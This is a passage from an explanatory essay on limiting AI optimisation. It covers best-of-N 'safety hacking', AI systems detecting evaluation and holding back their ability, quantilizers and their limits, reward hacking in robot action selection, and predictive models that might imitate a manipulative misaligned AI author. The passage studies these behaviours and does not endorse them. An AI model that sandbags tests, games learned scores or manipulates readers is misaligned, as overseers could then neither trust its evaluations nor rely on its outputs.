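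The judge's mistake stays the same, but searching harder for a high score makes it matter more. Training that rewards high scores can have the same effect. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines "safety hacking" as a selection procedure releasing an unsafe output that a learned safety score had approved. Releasing nothing doesn't count, so a procedure can always avoid safety hacking by refusing to answer.

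A system may also perform below its ability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

A single artifact never sets an upper limit on its maker's ability, but repeated failures are increasingly strong evidence of a limit if the maker doesn't change its behavior in response to the test. Suppose a maker with a given ability would show it in 90% of tests. If ten independent tests show no sign of that ability, the maker almost certainly lacks it.

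Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system with the ability would hold it back in every test. Such a system then has at least a 50% chance of showing no sign of the ability, however many tests it takes. Finding no sign therefore favours the absence of the ability by a likelihood ratio of at most 2. Someone who began with even odds would still have to give at least a one in three chance that the system has the ability.

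A "within the band" verdict therefore sets no upper limit on what an AI system can do. To set one, testers would need separate evidence that the system was not holding back. The verdict is also no reason to assume that a particular system is holding back, since a weak system would get the same result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a way to limit the producer that doesn't require anyone to recognise harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea.

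1. Start with a distribution *γ* over possible actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.
2. Rank the actions by how well they are expected to serve a stated goal.
3. Keep only the best fraction *q* of the distribution.
4. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to the original probabilities.

With *q* = 1 the quantilizer just imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer, which always takes the highest-ranked action available.

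The safety guarantee follows from the last step. Narrowing the choice to a fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/*q*, so the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) of taking action *a* is at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a* that the stated goal leaves out, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)·*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *γ*(*a*)·*c*(*a*).

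The last sum is the expected harm from imitating people. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that. If people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes one at most once in 10,000.

The risk reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1%. If they are no more common there than elsewhere, it stays at one in a million. In the selection example above, where harmful outputs always score highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose a harmful one 10% of the time, whereas a maximizer with enough candidates would almost always choose one.

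The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. It also makes outputs beyond the human band very rare, because a quantilizer can only rarely take actions that people almost never take. This limits how useful the quantilizer can be. With *q* = 0.01, its work is about as good as the best of a few hundred human attempts.

Picking the best of *N* samples, a common technique with language models, comes with a similar guarantee. The harm of the chosen sample can't exceed the total harm of all *N*, so its expected harm is at most *N* times that of a single sample. MIRI reports that quantilizing is the best strategy under this kind of cap.

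### What the guarantee assumes

The cap is useful only if the human distribution is already very safe. If people cause a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, then with *q* = 0.01 the cap is a one in ten chance of disaster.

The unstated effects of an action must also be mainly harmful. Suppose ordinary actions do, on average, 10 units of harm and 11 units of good that the stated goal leaves out, for a net gain of 1 unit. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could do up to 1,000 units of harm and none of the good. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the unstated effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

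Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers beat a system trained to maximise the stated score in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only environment where the guarantee applied.

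A shortage of examples may be part of the reason. Pinball had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% is only about four games to learn from. The one clear success came in the environment with the most recordings, 3,835.

Repeated decisions weaken the cap quickly. If a quantilizer makes *n* decisions in sequence, choosing each from the top fraction *q*, the harm from particular combinations can grow by a factor of up to (1/*q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.01, five decisions raise the cap from 100 to ten billion, which is too high to protect anyone. To keep the cap for all five at about 100, the quantilizer would have to choose each step from the top 40%, which is barely selective. It could instead rank whole plans, but that requires knowing how likely people are to carry out each one.

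The weakest assumption is probably that the distribution is human. In practice it would come from a model trained on human behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues argue that such a model can't rule out actions in situations it has never seen. Suppose people would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 because it lacks the evidence to exclude it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could then take that action one time in 100 instead of never.

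Cohen and colleagues prove their result for the penalty that AI companies use, but the same gap between people and a model of people affects a quantilizer. They also show that, in theory, more training data closes the gap extremely slowly, because simple situations that nobody has met before keep turning up. When they trained a language model with such a penalty, it exploited the fact that the original model still gave simple behaviour some probability, an outcome they call bad but not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but in 2024 they had no practical version to test.

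Researchers are still looking for a practical way to limit selection. Drawing 100 samples and picking one of the best is easy, but a writer in a comment thread at Forethought, a research organisation, says how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Two papers address the narrower problem of picking the best of many samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike a model's typical ones, since a learned score is most reliable on typical answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the selected robot actions increasingly had overoptimistic scores as the number of candidates grew. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly. These methods start from an AI model's outputs rather than human ones, so even a perfect cap would be relative to what that model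 already does.

### Ask a model to predict human work

Hubinger and colleagues consider another way to use human work as a standard. They treat a language model as a predictor that takes some text as evidence and estimates what else would exist in a world containing that text. A user might give it the opening of a research paper and ask for the rest. If the model predicts what a careful human researcher would write, the result should be about as safe as that researcher's work.

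But the model must also infer who the author is, and the quality of the requested work is evidence about that. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players were most likely brilliant humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. After the results of late 2026, a model asked for a proof of a famous conjecture would have similar reason to expect an AI author.

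Let *r* be the fact that a text is as good as the user requested. By Bayes' rule,

P(AI | *r*) / P(human | *r*) = [P(*r* | AI) / P(*r* | human)] · [P(AI) / P(human)].

As requests become more impressive, humans meet them less often and the first ratio grows. The figures in the table are invented. The last two columns give the probability that the author is an AI when the model's prior probability of AI authorship is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

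| Requested work | Human texts this good | AI texts this good | AI author, from 1 in 100 | AI author, from 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 5% | 0.005% |
| Excellent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Better than almost any human work | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

Predicting what an AI author would write can be dangerous if the model rates a misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, as the most likely author. The model may then predict text that such an AI would write to manipulate its readers. This could happen even if no such AI exists, because the prediction depends on the probability the model assigns to each possible author. The text could be harmful even if the model is no more capable than a person.

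Hubinger and colleagues give an example from GPT-3.5. The model wrote a bland article on the future of AI and, at the end, attributed it to an AI writer. When they put the byline at the top, the model named "Sophia" as the author. The model may have inferred an AI author from the quality of its own text, but the researchers acknowledge that its later training could also have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

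The table describes an ideal predictor, and existing models don't follow Bayes' rule closely. Laubrock told models what share of the texts came from AI. The original models changed their answers by less than Bayes' rule requires, and most of the versions with further training changed them by more. Both groups changed their answers in the right direction, but the exact figures may not hold for any real model. The experiment also tested how models answer a question about authorship, not which authors they imitate when they write.

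### Ways to keep the predicted author human

The simplest reply is to ask for less. If the user accepts at most a 5% chance of an AI author and the initial probability is 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 5, which allows the competent work in the table but not the excellent work. Hubinger and colleagues advise against requesting more than the model can deliver, because this raises the chance of an AI author without improving the result. A user could make each request more demanding than the last and stop when the answers no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach might reach the level of the best human groups but can't safely go beyond it.

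Another reply is to lower the initial probability, for example by training only on text from before capable AI existed. The last column shows how much this could help, though it would mean giving up a lot of recent data. Asking only about the near future helps less, because rapid progress is more likely to come from an AI.

A clever request can also reduce the chance that an AI wrote the text only so far because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a superintelligence that already existed could fake almost any evidence. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that one exists, and the request describes something that people would produce with a probability of one in a million. If a superintelligence would certainly fake it, the AI explanation is 100 times as likely as the human one. That assumption seems too strong, since such an AI might have no interest in this text. But even if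 it would fake the text only 1% of the time, the two explanations would be equally likely.

Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only human authors. They would have to find nearly all of it, and a capable AI could still influence what humans write.

A user could also split a large problem into small parts and ask about each one, so that each answer is less surprising. But if each of 100 independent runs has a 1% chance of a malign author, there is a 63% chance that at least one run has one. The risk is lower if the runs are strongly correlated. Feeding the answers back into the model as new evidence would undo much of the benefit, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is more surprising than the original request.

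A proof that a computer can check is safer to accept from an unknown author than an essay. Hubinger and colleagues doubted in 2023 that such proofs would help much, because people could formally verify almost none of what they want from a powerful AI. Mathematics is now a large exception, but the objection still applies to most other work, including advice on policy or AI safety.

Bengio and colleagues avoid the question of authorship by proposing a system, the Scientist AI, that would estimate the probability that a statement is true instead of producing human-like text. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed *x*" from "*x*", so the system would treat a manipulative text as evidence about its author rather than as an example to imitate. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A separate check would withhold answers whose estimated risk of harm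 was too high.

They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, mainly because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training would favour that pattern. The proof depends heavily on such predictors being rare to begin with, which they argue is plausible but have not shown for a real system. They also say what the step that labels claims must do, but give no algorithm for it, and they don't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.
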